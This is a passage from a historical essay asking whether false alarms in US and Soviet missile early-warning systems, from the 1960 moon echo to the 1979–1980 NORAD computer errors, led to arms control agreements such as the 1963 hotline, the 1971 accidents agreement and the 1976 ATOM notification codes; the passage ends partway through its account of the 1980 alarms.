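# Near misses and arms control: have false alarms in automated systems led to international agreements?

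## What is a near miss, and what would show that one led to an agreement?

An early-warning system is the set of satellites, radars and computers that detect missile launches and report them to military commanders. The United States and the Soviet Union began building these systems around 1960 because a nuclear missile can travel between them in about half an hour, and each government wanted warning before it landed. Several times since then, the systems have reported attacks that were not happening. The best-known false alarms occurred in the United States in November 1979 and June 1980, and in the Soviet Union in September 1983.

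Writers seldom test the claim, common in popular accounts, that such episodes frightened leaders into arms control. It is not obviously true, because Washington and Moscow signed agreements about nuclear accidents before the famous alarms as well as after them, and their negotiators had many other reasons to talk. To show that a false alarm caused an agreement, one has to find out what the negotiators knew about it and when, and whether they would have signed anyway.

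### From the sensor to the president

Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater, investigated the American warning system in 1980. They explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that a warning would normally start with satellites, which detect the infrared light of a burning missile motor. Some minutes later, ground radars should detect the missile itself. The designers wanted sensors that relied on different physics, so that officers could check one against the other.

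The data then went to four command posts: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian headquarters in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and a backup centre in Maryland. The satellites and one type of radar that watched for submarine attacks sent data directly to all four posts. All other sensors sent data only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed on the results. A duty officer in Nebraska therefore had two displays of a submarine attack, one directly from the sensors and one from NORAD, which could differ.

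When a signal looked threatening or ambiguous, the four posts held a conference call. At the lowest level, the missile display conference, duty officers compared their information. They held 1,544 of these in 1979 for events that posed no threat, and 78 for detections that might have been threats. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started protective steps like readying airborne command posts for take-off. Hart and Goldwater counted four of these conferences in 1979 and 1980. The president would have joined only at the top level, the missile attack conference, and nobody had convened one by October 1980.

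All this had to happen in very little time. Satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University. The older northern radars gave about 15 minutes, and the radars watching for submarine missiles off the American coast gave three to seven. The president gets only part of that time, because officers have to assess the alarm and crews have to carry out any order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites estimates that the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information and decide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, estimates two to three minutes at best.

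Colonel William Odom, a military aide in the White House, experienced a false alarm on 3 October 1979. At four in the morning the Pentagon put him on a threat assessment call because one of three radars on the West Coast had reported, with "high confidence", a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a memo to the national security adviser, Odom (1979) recalled wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". No second radar confirmed the track, the predicted time of impact passed, and the duty officer decided against waking anyone more senior. The radar had been tracking an old rocket body as it fell out of orbit.

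Soviet leaders had less time than American leaders to respond to an alarm, and they planned to do less in that time. The Carnegie Endowment (2015), a research institute, says Russia would have just 10 minutes to respond to a missile from a submarine in the Norwegian Sea, and the United States about twice as long. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has pieced together the Soviet procedure from semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how the early-warning system graded each alarm as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. The alarm went up to the General Staff, probably after lower command centres had evaluated it. A duty officer there set up a call between the political and military leaders, who could together issue what Podvig calls a preliminary command.

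That preliminary command only switched on the Soviet launch network, which in peacetime was physically unable to carry out an order to fire. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leaders decided whether to launch. If this is right, a false alarm could have reached the Kremlin without starting a war. Podvig adds that the Soviet system did technically allow a launch on warning alone, at great risk, and that Russian doctrine since 2020 explicitly mentions that option.

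Launch on warning means firing missiles in response to a warning, before any enemy warhead has exploded. Launch under attack means firing once commanders have confirmed that an attack is under way, which in Russian usage normally implies that some warheads have already exploded. American officials used the phrase more loosely. The "launch-under-attack" option that Odom criticised in a 1979 memo, published by the National Security Archive (2019), involved firing Minuteman missiles in response to electronic warnings, which most people would call launch on warning. Automated retaliation goes further, with machines taking over some or all of the steps that lead to a retaliatory strike.

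### Where an error can enter

Some errors begin at the sensor. Warning satellites and radars have to be sensitive enough never to miss a launch, so they inevitably detect other things too. In 1960 a new American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which led to a report of a missile attack.

Other false alarms begin in the computers or the lines that connect them. In November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack fed false warnings to NORAD's live displays, and in June 1980 a faulty chip put the digit 2 where zeros belonged in messages to the other command posts. The sensors had detected no attack either time. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that equipment failures like the one in June 1980 might happen two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of them before then.

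Hart and Goldwater were reassured that trained officers judged the data at every step, and judged it correctly. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified documents, is less reassuring. Officers could see from the sensor data that no attack was under way, but they still gave a lot of weight to a display full of random numbers because their checklists told them to. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, adds that so few minutes are available that the procedures have to be almost automatic, which may leave no time to notice a mistake, let alone correct it.

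### Which events count, and which agreements

A false alarm is a warning system's report of an attack that is not happening. A near miss is an event that could have led to disaster but did not, whether because of safeguards, judgement or luck. Many false alarms hardly count as near misses, because duty officers dismiss them within minutes. It is debatable whether even the famous ones were near misses. Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war in June 1980, and according to Podvig's account of Soviet procedure, a launch after the 1983 alarm would have required several more decisions.

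The true level of danger may not matter much in explaining an agreement, though, because leaders act on what they believe happened. Negotiators could agree to a treaty after a harmless alarm that they thought had nearly caused a catastrophe, and a dangerous alarm could lead to nothing if only the operators on duty knew about it.

People often confuse three other kinds of event with false alarms. One is nuclear accidents, which involve the weapons themselves, as when the US Air Force unknowingly moved nuclear-tipped cruise missiles between two bases in 2007. Podvig distinguishes accidents from false alarms because an accidental detonation, though terrible, would in most cases probably not start a nuclear exchange.

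A near miss can occur without any malfunction, when one side suspects that the other's military exercise is cover for a real attack. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior figures in Moscow had this fear, to varying degrees, about NATO exercises in 1983. It is uncertain how strong the fear was, and other records from the National Security Archive suggest that some Soviet leaders were "rattling their pots and pans" for political advantage.

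Finally, a crisis is an open confrontation, such as the one over Cuba in 1962, in which leaders know that they are in danger and roughly why. False alarms can happen during a crisis and are more dangerous then. But an agreement that followed the Cuban crisis is evidence about the effects of crises, and offers little evidence about the effects of faulty computers.

An arms control agreement, in the broad sense used here, is any agreement between states that limits weapons or regulates how governments handle them, whether or not it is legally binding. Some cut arsenals, such as the 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Others, called risk-reduction agreements, leave arsenals unchanged and provide for communication, notification or rules of conduct. One such agreement set up the hotline between Washington and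 Moscow. Others set up incident channels, through which one government tells another of a dangerous event.

Political pledges are statements of intent with no legal force. Several recent ones concern human control, the requirement that a person rather than a machine decide whether to use force. A pledge counts as an agreement here only if governments make it jointly, which excludes unilateral declarations such as the Soviet Union's 1982 promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

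A false alarm might understandably lead two governments to install a better telephone line. Many more steps lie between a faulty chip and the destruction of thousands of warheads, and evidence that a false alarm led to the telephone line does not show that one led to cuts in warheads.

### Five tests and four routes

Suppose, then, that someone claims that a particular alarm led to a particular agreement. Five questions help to check it:

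1. Did the negotiators know of the event? Secrecy can rule this out. The American alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980 were in the newspapers within weeks, but the public did not learn of a smaller one on 28 May for decades.
2. Does the timing fit? The alarm has to come before the decision to seek an agreement, and not merely before the signing ceremony. If a draft was already circulating, something else had prompted it.
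3. Did anyone cite the event in the talks, or in the memos and instructions behind them?
4. Does the agreement address the fault that occurred? A hotline cannot repair a chip. It could, however, help one government explain to the other why its bomber crews had just started their engines.
5. Would rival causes have sufficed? A general fear of accidental war, a thaw in relations or an approaching election might have produced the same text without any alarm.

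An alarm cannot have led to an agreement if the negotiators had never heard of it or had settled the text before it happened. But passing those two tests proves very little, since negotiators know of many earlier events that do not influence them. A citation in the talks is stronger evidence, although diplomats also cite things for effect. The question about rival causes is the hardest because answering it requires judging what would have happened without the alarm. The answer may well be a matter of degree, since an alarm might speed up an agreement that was coming anyway or add one clause to it.

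An alarm could lead to an agreement in at least four ways. Frightened leaders may look for a way to prevent another one. The rival government may complain, forcing the subject onto the diplomatic agenda. Legislators and the public may press their own government to act. Or advocates and officials may cite the alarm years later to argue for something they already want.

The last of these leaves the most visible traces but needs the most caution, because stories change as people retell them. In one of the best known, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, in the night with news of 2,200 incoming Soviet missiles. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to 9 November 1979. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association on the fortieth anniversary of the November alarm, dates it to 3 June 1980. A story can persuade people even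 if its date is wrong, so its later popularity is weak evidence of its influence at the time.

### Weighing the evidence

Historians and political scientists call this kind of work process tracing. They test a causal claim about a single case by checking whether each step it implies left evidence. If fear among leaders produced an agreement, for example, there should be signs that the leaders heard of the alarm, worried about it, and asked for proposals, and that those proposals became the agreement's text. A gap at any step weakens the claim, and weakens it more if evidence of that step was likely to have existed and survived.

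Suppose, using invented numbers, that before opening the archives a historian thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a particular alarm contributed to a particular agreement. If it did, the historian puts the probability that the record of the talks cites the alarm at 0.7. If it did not, the probability of a citation is still 0.2, because diplomats mention many things.

Now imagine 100 such cases. The alarm mattered in 30 of them, and 21 of those contain a citation. It did not matter in the other 70, but 14 of those also contain one. The alarm therefore mattered in 21 of the 35 cases with a citation, so finding a citation raises the probability that it mattered from 0.3 to 21/35, or 0.6. The alarm mattered in 9 of the 65 cases without a citation, so finding none lowers the probability to 9/65, or about 0.14. A citation doubles the probability but does not prove that the alarm mattered, because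 in 14 of the 35 cases diplomats mentioned an alarm that had made no difference.

Secrecy weakens the evidence from a missing citation much more than the evidence from one that is found. Suppose that only a random half of the records are open. The chance of finding a citation then falls to 0.35 if the alarm mattered and 0.1 if it did not. Finding one still raises the probability that the alarm mattered to 0.6, because both chances have halved. But finding none now lowers it only to about 0.24, since a citation may be in a closed file. In practice, the closed half is unlikely to be random. The Pentagon released the defence secretary's memo to Carter about the June 1980 alarms with so much blacked out that the National Security Archive complained of overzealous reviewers.

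The problem is worse on the Soviet side. Podvig calls the documentary evidence on nuclear accidents "virtually nonexistent", though he is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known. But knowing that an alarm happened doesn't show what anyone in Moscow did about it. Sometimes the agreement itself is hidden. In September 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a protocol on the urgent messages they would send each other after a nuclear incident. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the protocol may have been entirely secret until the Carter presidential library released it in 2013. If so, a historian searching the public record in 2012 could reasonably have concluded that no such agreement existed.

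## Why did Washington and Moscow agree to report false alarms before 1979?

The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents in September 1971 that required them to tell each other about certain false alarms. This was eight years before a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's screens in November 1979, so the famous alarms from 1979 onward cannot have produced the basic rule. Earlier alarms might have, since American warning systems had made serious errors in 1960 and 1962.

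### The alarms of 1960 and 1962

On 5 October 1960, NORAD's new radar at Thule, Greenland, indicated a massive Soviet missile attack. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) puts the reported certainty at 99.9 percent. The radar reported dozens of missiles, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, and NORAD went to its highest level of alert.

The radar had picked up the moon rising over Norway. Radar measures an object's distance by timing its echo. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds, much longer than the designers had allowed for, so the equipment matched it to a later pulse and placed the source far too close. Officers soon realised that the report was false, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York that week for the United Nations General Assembly, which made an attack seem unlikely. The story was public by the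 following spring, when *Reader's Digest* ran a dramatic account, so diplomats on both sides could have known about it.

The errors of 1962 came at a much worse time. That October, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries were close to war for almost two weeks. On 28 October, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba was about to land near Tampa, Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such a launch when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. The political scientist Scott Sagan reconstructed the incident three decades later. The National Security Archive describes the false warnings of the Cuban crisis as "virtually unknown for many years", so they probably did not cause the agreement that diplomats signed eight months later.

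### A hotline for slow messages

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev noticed how slowly their messages travelled. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October, which offered a way out of the crisis, took nearly twelve hours to get from Moscow to Kennedy's desk. Two days later, Khrushchev had his acceptance of a settlement read out on Moscow radio, partly to save time. The delay came from people translating, encoding and delivering long letters through embassies, and had nothing to do with automated warning systems.

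On 12 December 1962 the United States submitted a working paper, "Reduction of the Risk of War Through Accident, Miscalculation, or Failure of Communication", to the disarmament conference in Geneva. It proposed, among other things, direct links between capitals. Steven Miller, writing for the Stanley Center for Peace and Security (2020), summarises its argument that governments easily misread each other and that one may take the other's accident for a deliberate act, especially in a crisis. Shortly before the two governments signed an agreement to set up a direct link in June 1963, Kennedy said it could help to avoid "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings of the other's actions". They installed a teleprinter line, for written messages only, from Washington to Moscow through London and Scandinavia, with a radio circuit as backup.

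*Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, a State Department history, records that the Soviet Union had proposed better communications between heads of government before the Cuban missile crisis, along with advance notice of large military movements and an exchange of military missions. But Moscow would not separate these measures from its programme for general disarmament, which was making no progress. After the crisis, the Americans argued that governments could adopt such measures "either as a group or separately", and the hotline was the one both sides adopted.

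The Cuban crisis therefore does well on the five tests. The leaders had experienced the delay themselves. They had discussed a link beforehand, but decided on a separate agreement only afterwards. Kennedy cited delays in a crisis as the reason for it, and a faster line reduces those delays. Rival causes, such as the general fear of surprise attack, had existed for years without producing a hotline. The word "accident" in the working paper's title shows that American officials were also thinking about mishaps, but they could have done so even without the moon and Moorestown false alarms.

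### What the 1971 agreement requires

The first agreement to mention warning systems came eight years later. The US secretary of state, William Rogers, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War in Washington on 30 September 1971, and it took effect the same day.

Under Article 1, each side promises to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its safeguards against the accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. There is no inspection and no common standard.

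Article 2 requires each side to notify the other immediately if an accident, an unauthorised act or another unexplained incident might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The country that owns the weapon must also try to make it harmless or destroy it before it does any damage.

Article 3 covers false alarms. Each side must tell the other at once if its warning systems detect "unidentified objects", or if something seems to be interfering with those systems or their communications. The duty applies only if either event could create a risk of nuclear war between the two countries.

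Article 4 requires each country to notify the other in advance of any planned missile launch that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. Article 5 covers other unexplained nuclear incidents. Each side must act to reduce the chance that the other will misread its actions, and may send or request information. Article 6 makes the hotline the main channel for urgent messages. The remaining articles cover consultations, the agreement's unlimited duration and its entry into force.

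Article 3 closely fits the moon alarm of 1960, because the moon was, for a while, an unidentified object on a warning radar. It fits the later American alarms less well, because when test software or a faulty chip makes a screen show missiles, no sensor has detected an object and nobody has interfered with the warning system. A strict reader could conclude that the duty to report covers sensor errors but not computer errors.

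The condition about risk also creates a difficulty. Each government decides for itself whether an event could have led to war, and officers usually discover that an alarm is false within minutes. By the time anyone drafts a notification, the government can reasonably argue that the danger has passed and there is nothing to report. The article is most useful while an alarm is still unexplained, when one government can ask the other whether the objects are its own.

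### Who wanted the agreement, and why

The agreement came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in November 1969 and dealt mainly with long-range missiles and defences against them. According to the State Department's narrative, republished by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), early discussions alongside the main talks showed that both sides worried about accidental war. The delegations then set up two working groups, one on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and one on improving the hotline. They had settled the main points by the summer of 1971.

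In the records of 1970, the closest the SALT negotiators came to discussing a false alarm was an argument that spring about launch on warning. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency later reconstructed it in *The Launch on Warning Question in the First Phase of SALT* (1973). On 27 April Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet delegate, remarked that early-warning systems were constantly improving, and that an attacker might therefore find missile silos empty because the missiles had already been launched.

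On 12 May, Gerard Smith, the chief American delegate, asked whether Semenov meant that a government should launch "solely on the possibly fallible reading of signals from its early-warning systems". Smith added that this would be hard to reconcile with real concern about accidental launches. In ACDA's account, he did not support his point with any actual false alarm, such as the one involving the moon over Norway.

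The Soviet general Nikolai Ogarkov complained privately to his American counterpart, Royal Allison, that a military man should have known the answer. He claimed that Soviet forces had been following doctrine from American manuals. The Americans began to suspect that Moscow thought launch on warning was US policy. On 19 May Smith quoted the US defence secretary, Melvin Laird, who had called launch on warning "a very dangerous strategy", and Semenov thanked him for the clarification. Semenov had already said that the remark about empty silos had nothing to do with accidental, unauthorised or provocative launches.

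In the talks, a "provocative" attack meant one by a third country that might drag the two superpowers into war with each other, and both had China in mind. Moscow seems to have cared more about such an attack than about warning systems. That summer Semenov handed Smith a note at a concert in Vienna. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, thought the note came close to proposing an alliance against countries that committed provocative acts.

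Kissinger discussed the note with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, on 9 July 1970, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. On accidental war, Kissinger said the technical means of notification were under study and should cause no great difficulty. He said the political cooperation the Soviets were suggesting was a much bigger matter, because it would change relations among the great powers. Dobrynin answered that Moscow would drop any clause that offended the Americans, and that an agreement on provocative attack was what mattered politically to the Soviet Union.

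Washington was wary of going too far even on the technical side. In May it had ordered changes to one of Smith's draft statements so that nobody could take it as an offer of joint systems to deal with accidental or unauthorised launches. The agreement the two governments eventually signed keeps the part that Kissinger had expected to be easy, but contains neither joint systems nor an alliance against third countries.

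The state of the main talks strongly influenced when the accidents agreement was signed. By August 1971, the talks had gone on for almost two years without producing an agreement to limit weapons. The National Security Council's *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971) conveyed Nixon's decision that the United States was ready to conclude the accidents agreement without waiting for agreement on the rest. It would be an executive agreement, which needs no Senate vote, but Nixon wanted to consult Congress and the allies before signing.

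In September Smith sent Kissinger a draft communiqué to mark the end of that round of talks. Smith (1971) wrote in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation* that the two agreements due for signature would have "a positive influence on the continuing negotiations on limiting strategic arms". They gave both governments a concrete result from the talks while the harder bargaining over missiles continued.

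### Imagined accidents and real ones

None of these documents gives a false alarm as a reason for the agreement. The US State Department's index to its published SALT records has headings for accidental or unauthorised attacks, for provocative attacks and for the hotline, but none for false alarms. That is only weak evidence, since editors chose both the documents and the headings, and could easily have filed a passing reference to 1960 under another heading. The official narrative calls it "conceivable" that a technical malfunction, a human failure or a misinterpreted incident could start a nuclear war, but names no case in which one nearly had.

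Two bomber crashes are more plausible influences on Article 2, which deals with weapons that might detonate, than the moon alarm is on Article 3. In January 1966 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs broke up over Palomares, in Spain, after colliding with a tanker aircraft. Two years later another crashed near Thule, a few miles from the radar that had produced the moon alarm. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, but both scattered radioactive material and made headlines around the world. Even so, the agreement would look much the same if officials had simply listed what could go wrong.

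Half of Article 3 suggests that they did something like this. It covers interference with warning systems, such as jamming, which played no part in the moon alarm or the Moorestown alarm. New technology gave the drafters a reason to think about such things. The United States was preparing to deploy satellites that could detect missile launches, and Semenov had told the Americans that warning systems were improving. More sensors would detect more unidentified objects, and there would be more equipment that an enemy might try to blind.

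Judged by the five tests, the case that the 1960 alarm led to the agreement is weak. The alarm happened before the talks, and American negotiators could have known about it, but it came eleven years before the signing and nobody appears to have cited it. The best evidence for its influence is the match with Article 3, although anyone who understood how a warning radar works could have written the same words. There were also strong rival causes: Soviet interest in an understanding about China, both governments' wish for an early success, and a fear of accidental war that was already in the title of the 1962 working paper. The alarm may have contributed to that fear, but it is hard to believe that the agreement would have failed without it.

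Imagined accidents were also easier for the diplomats to discuss than real ones. To discuss a real alarm, a government has to admit that its equipment failed and explain how its forces reacted, which gives away military secrets and may embarrass the generals. Ogarkov's irritation in May 1970, when Smith had asked only about doctrine, shows how sensitive the subject was. The delegations could write rules for hypothetical accidents without either side having to admit a failure.

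### The secret codes of 1976

The second agreement that Rogers and Gromyko signed on 30 September 1971 was meant to improve the hotline by adding two satellite circuits, one through the American-led Intelsat system and one through Soviet Molniya satellites. The US Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977), a paper for the president's national security adviser, lists both circuits as reliable but still not officially in service. Meanwhile, messages went by cable, on one circuit through London and another through Rome.

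According to the paper, a message of two or three sentences could reach Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval. Each side wrote in its own language, and translating an official Soviet message had usually taken about ten minutes. If Soviet translators worked at the same speed, a question and its answer would each take five minutes to send and ten to translate. The exchange would then last 30 minutes, not counting time for the leaders to think, which is roughly how long a missile takes to fly between the two countries. Very short messages would probably go faster, but not by enough to leave a comfortable margin.

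The two governments tried to speed up notification with a secret protocol of 30 September 1976, which took effect on 30 March 1977. It provided six code messages, each consisting of the word ATOM and a number. Each side kept the full agreed text for each code, so either could tell the other what kind of emergency it was without first drafting or translating a message.

| Code | Situation | Purpose |
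|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accident, unauthorised act or unexplained incident in which a nuclear weapon may have detonated | To inform |
| ATOM 222 | Warning systems have detected unidentified objects | To ask for clarification |
| ATOM 333 | Someone or something has interfered with warning systems or their communications | To ask for clarification |
| ATOM 444 | A missile without a nuclear weapon has failed and may fly beyond the sender's territory in a direction that looks threatening | To inform |
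| ATOM 555 | An unexplained nuclear incident in which the sender might misread the other side's actions | To ask for clarification |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident in which the other side might misread the sender's actions | To inform |

The protocol mostly put the 1971 duties into a form that officers could use quickly, but it also filled some gaps. Article 4 of the 1971 agreement covered only planned launches, whereas ATOM 444 dealt with a test missile that went off course. The protocol also required a government that received one of the three requests for clarification to urgently send the relevant information it had. For the other three messages, it had to send only what it considered necessary.

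ATOM 222 is the code for a false alarm or one not yet explained. In the agreed text, the sender reports the detection of unidentified objects, asks for urgent clarification and promises further information. It is unclear how much this would help in a real emergency. A government that had launched an attack would also deny that the objects were its missiles, so a denial alone should not reassure anyone. An answer would be more useful if the sender could check it, for example if Moscow said a space rocket had just taken off from a known site and the radar track matched.

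The protocol was probably secret for bureaucratic reasons. It came from the Standing Consultative Commission, which the two governments had created under their 1972 treaty on missile defences. The commission's rules kept its proceedings private unless both sides agreed to publish them. The Pentagon paper that enclosed a copy of the protocol was classified because it described who could send a hotline message and from where. The protocol's stated purpose was to cut transmission time, and its text mentions no past incident.

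Washington and Moscow kept the agreement secret, so they cannot have meant it to calm the public after a scare. They were dealing with a problem that their own officials had foreseen. The codes had been in force for more than two and a half years by November 1979, although that does not show that anyone used them then.

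## What happened after the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980?

### The test scenario of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979 the warning display at NORAD's headquarters, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. NORAD had been testing its main computers, known as the 427M system, with software that simulated such an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. The system then automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as it was designed to do.

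*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded Defence Secretary Harold Brown's written explanation to President Carter. The officers at NORAD could not immediately tell that the attack was not real, so they began the procedures for a real one, and the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference. Within about a minute, officers at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command noticed that the warning conflicted with the sensor data. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have been tracking them were working normally and had detected no missiles, and the satellites had detected no launches. According to Brown, the conference conclusively judged the threat false in less than six minutes, and no nuclear-armed aircraft went on higher alert.

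By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war. It left Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington, without the president or the defence secretary.

Some details remain in dispute. According to a headline on the National Security Archive's enlarged 2020 posting about these alarms, the screens showed 1,400 missiles and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Brown's figure of six minutes, or with what NORAD officers told Senator Hart that December, that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. The officers had an interest in looking calm, but the sensors had detected nothing, which supports their account, and the headline's wording may be a mistake.

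Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported that somebody at NORAD had loaded the wrong tape. Forty years later, UPI (2019) repeated a version in which a lieutenant colonel fed a war-games tape into the wrong machine. The National Security Archive calls the story a distortion. A recorded test scenario did exist, but nobody has established how it got onto the live display. NORAD's investigators tried for four months to reproduce the failure, making their last attempt on 14 February 1980, but could not. Their commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

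NORAD was testing software on computers connected to the live warning system, which was a more serious problem than the mistake by one careless officer described in the wrong-tape story. NORAD officials had recognised the risk and asked for a separate test computer, but they did not get one because of a "lack of funds".

### Who telephoned Brzezinski?

The story of Brzezinski's 3 a.m. call comes from Robert Gates, who worked for Brzezinski and later ran the CIA. According to Gates's memoirs, Odom first called to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

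One version of Kimball's article gives the date as June 1980, but the IPS version, *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), gives it as 9 November 1979.

Odom should be the best witness, since he supposedly made the calls, but his notes fit the story badly. In his memo about the October 1979 radar alarm, he wrote that the White House switchboard alerted him at the lowest level of warning, and that Brzezinski would join only if the Pentagon moved up to what it called a NUCFLASH conference. The records of November 1979 and June 1980 describe threat assessment conferences and nothing higher.

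Odom could still have telephoned Brzezinski on his own initiative. But his comment on the June alarm, quoted in the National Security Archive's 2020 posting, was "I monitored the call last night – eerie". If he wrote this for Brzezinski, as he did many of his notes on warnings, it suggests that Brzezinski had slept through the night and didn't yet know about the call.

If the call did happen, June seems the more likely date. The June alarm began at about 2:26 in the morning, Washington time, and SAC's screens showed 200 missiles and then 2,020, close to the sequence Gates remembered. But when Brzezinski answered Carter's questions about the computers in a memo that week, *Missile Warning Incident* (1980), he did not mention that he had almost woken him. The story is too uncertain to support an argument about frightened leaders.

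### Brezhnev complains

American newspapers reported the November alarm within two days. On 13 November the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, gave Secretary of State Cyrus Vance an oral message for Carter from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Later accounts often date the message to 14 November, the date of the State Department's cable about it. Vance (1979) put the message sixth and last in his evening report to the president, after items on the American hostages in Iran, a possible nuclear test in the South Atlantic and medical teams for Nicaragua.

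Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and insisted that such errors must be excluded "not 99 but all 100 per cent". He was especially troubled by reports that nobody had told Carter or Brown at the time. He said the world could find itself on the brink of a precipice without the American president knowing. He did not ask for talks, or for the United States to notify him of future false alarms.

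Carter privately agreed with him on that point. According to the source notes in the State Department's document volume *National Security Policy*, Carter wrote on Brown's explanation that the alarm "was a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately". Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, called the explanation an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" and said nobody could work out from it what had happened.

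American officials showed Moscow none of this candour. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom told Brzezinski that Brezhnev's message was "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign", since the Soviet news agency TASS was already saying the same thing. NATO ministers were due to decide on 12 December whether to base new American intermediate-range missiles in Western Europe. Odom feared that a scare about American computers would cause street protests and affect the decision, so he wanted a sharp reply. Brown's staff thought a milder draft, which Odom called "the Gates version", was much too soft.

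The Pentagon's draft reply of 16 November called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and told him that making a fuss did not serve peace or strategic stability. Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, objected the same day. He wrote in a memo that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him (State Department, 1979). He also asked whether Americans would not worry if they heard of a similar Soviet alert. "Why do we have to be so gratuitously snotty", he wrote of the draft. His own version called Brezhnev's concern understandable, said that press reports had been incomplete, and agreed that there should be no errors in such matters.

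Shulman would have preferred to send no reply. When Odom reported this, Brzezinski wrote in the margin, "he is right!!" But Vance then approved the harsher text by accident and, although he reportedly disliked it, did not want to reopen the question. On 4 December a fairly junior State Department official, Robert Barry, delivered the reply to Aleksandr Bessmertnykh, the minister counsellor at the Soviet embassy. Brezhnev had written to Carter as one leader to another, so the choice of messenger was a snub. On 19 December the embassy answered that a "profound and natural concern" had prompted Brezhnev's message, that Moscow had not wanted a polemic, and that the American reply was unsatisfactory.

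The United States gave its allies a fuller explanation than it gave the Soviet Union. *TNF* (1979), a State Department cable of 28 November named after the planned "theater nuclear forces", supplied talking points for briefing NATO governments before Moscow could exploit the alarm. The Dutch defence ministry had already asked for information because it expected a question in parliament. The talking points mentioned the fighters and stressed that they carried no nuclear weapons, but left out the emergency command aircraft.

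Brezhnev's message and the published summaries of the later exchanges contain no reference to the 1971 accidents agreement and no proposal for a new one. Brezhnev could have argued that the agreement required Washington to report the alarm, and the Americans could have replied that its wording did not clearly cover computer errors, but neither government tried. There is also no sign that anyone in Washington thought of using the secret code messages of 1976. In his message, Brezhnev relied on unspecified "reports", probably from American newspapers.

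Brezhnev made no specific proposal for the Americans to negotiate. He was asking the United States to make its computers infallible, which no treaty could do. A proposal for prompt notification would have been harder to dismiss as propaganda, but it would also have required Moscow to report its own false alarms.

### Zeros that turned into twos

The next series of false alarms had a different cause. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a chip failed in the device that assembled the messages, and the device began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so 000 could become 002 or 200.

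NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed nothing unusual. Its officers could not see what they were sending, so when SAC telephoned to ask about the missiles, they did not know what SAC was looking at.

Brown described three incidents to Carter in a memo of 7 June, *False Missile Alert* (Defense Department, 1980). On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and at nearly the same time the backup centre in Maryland showed 9,000. NORAD began to look for the cause, but nobody took any other action.

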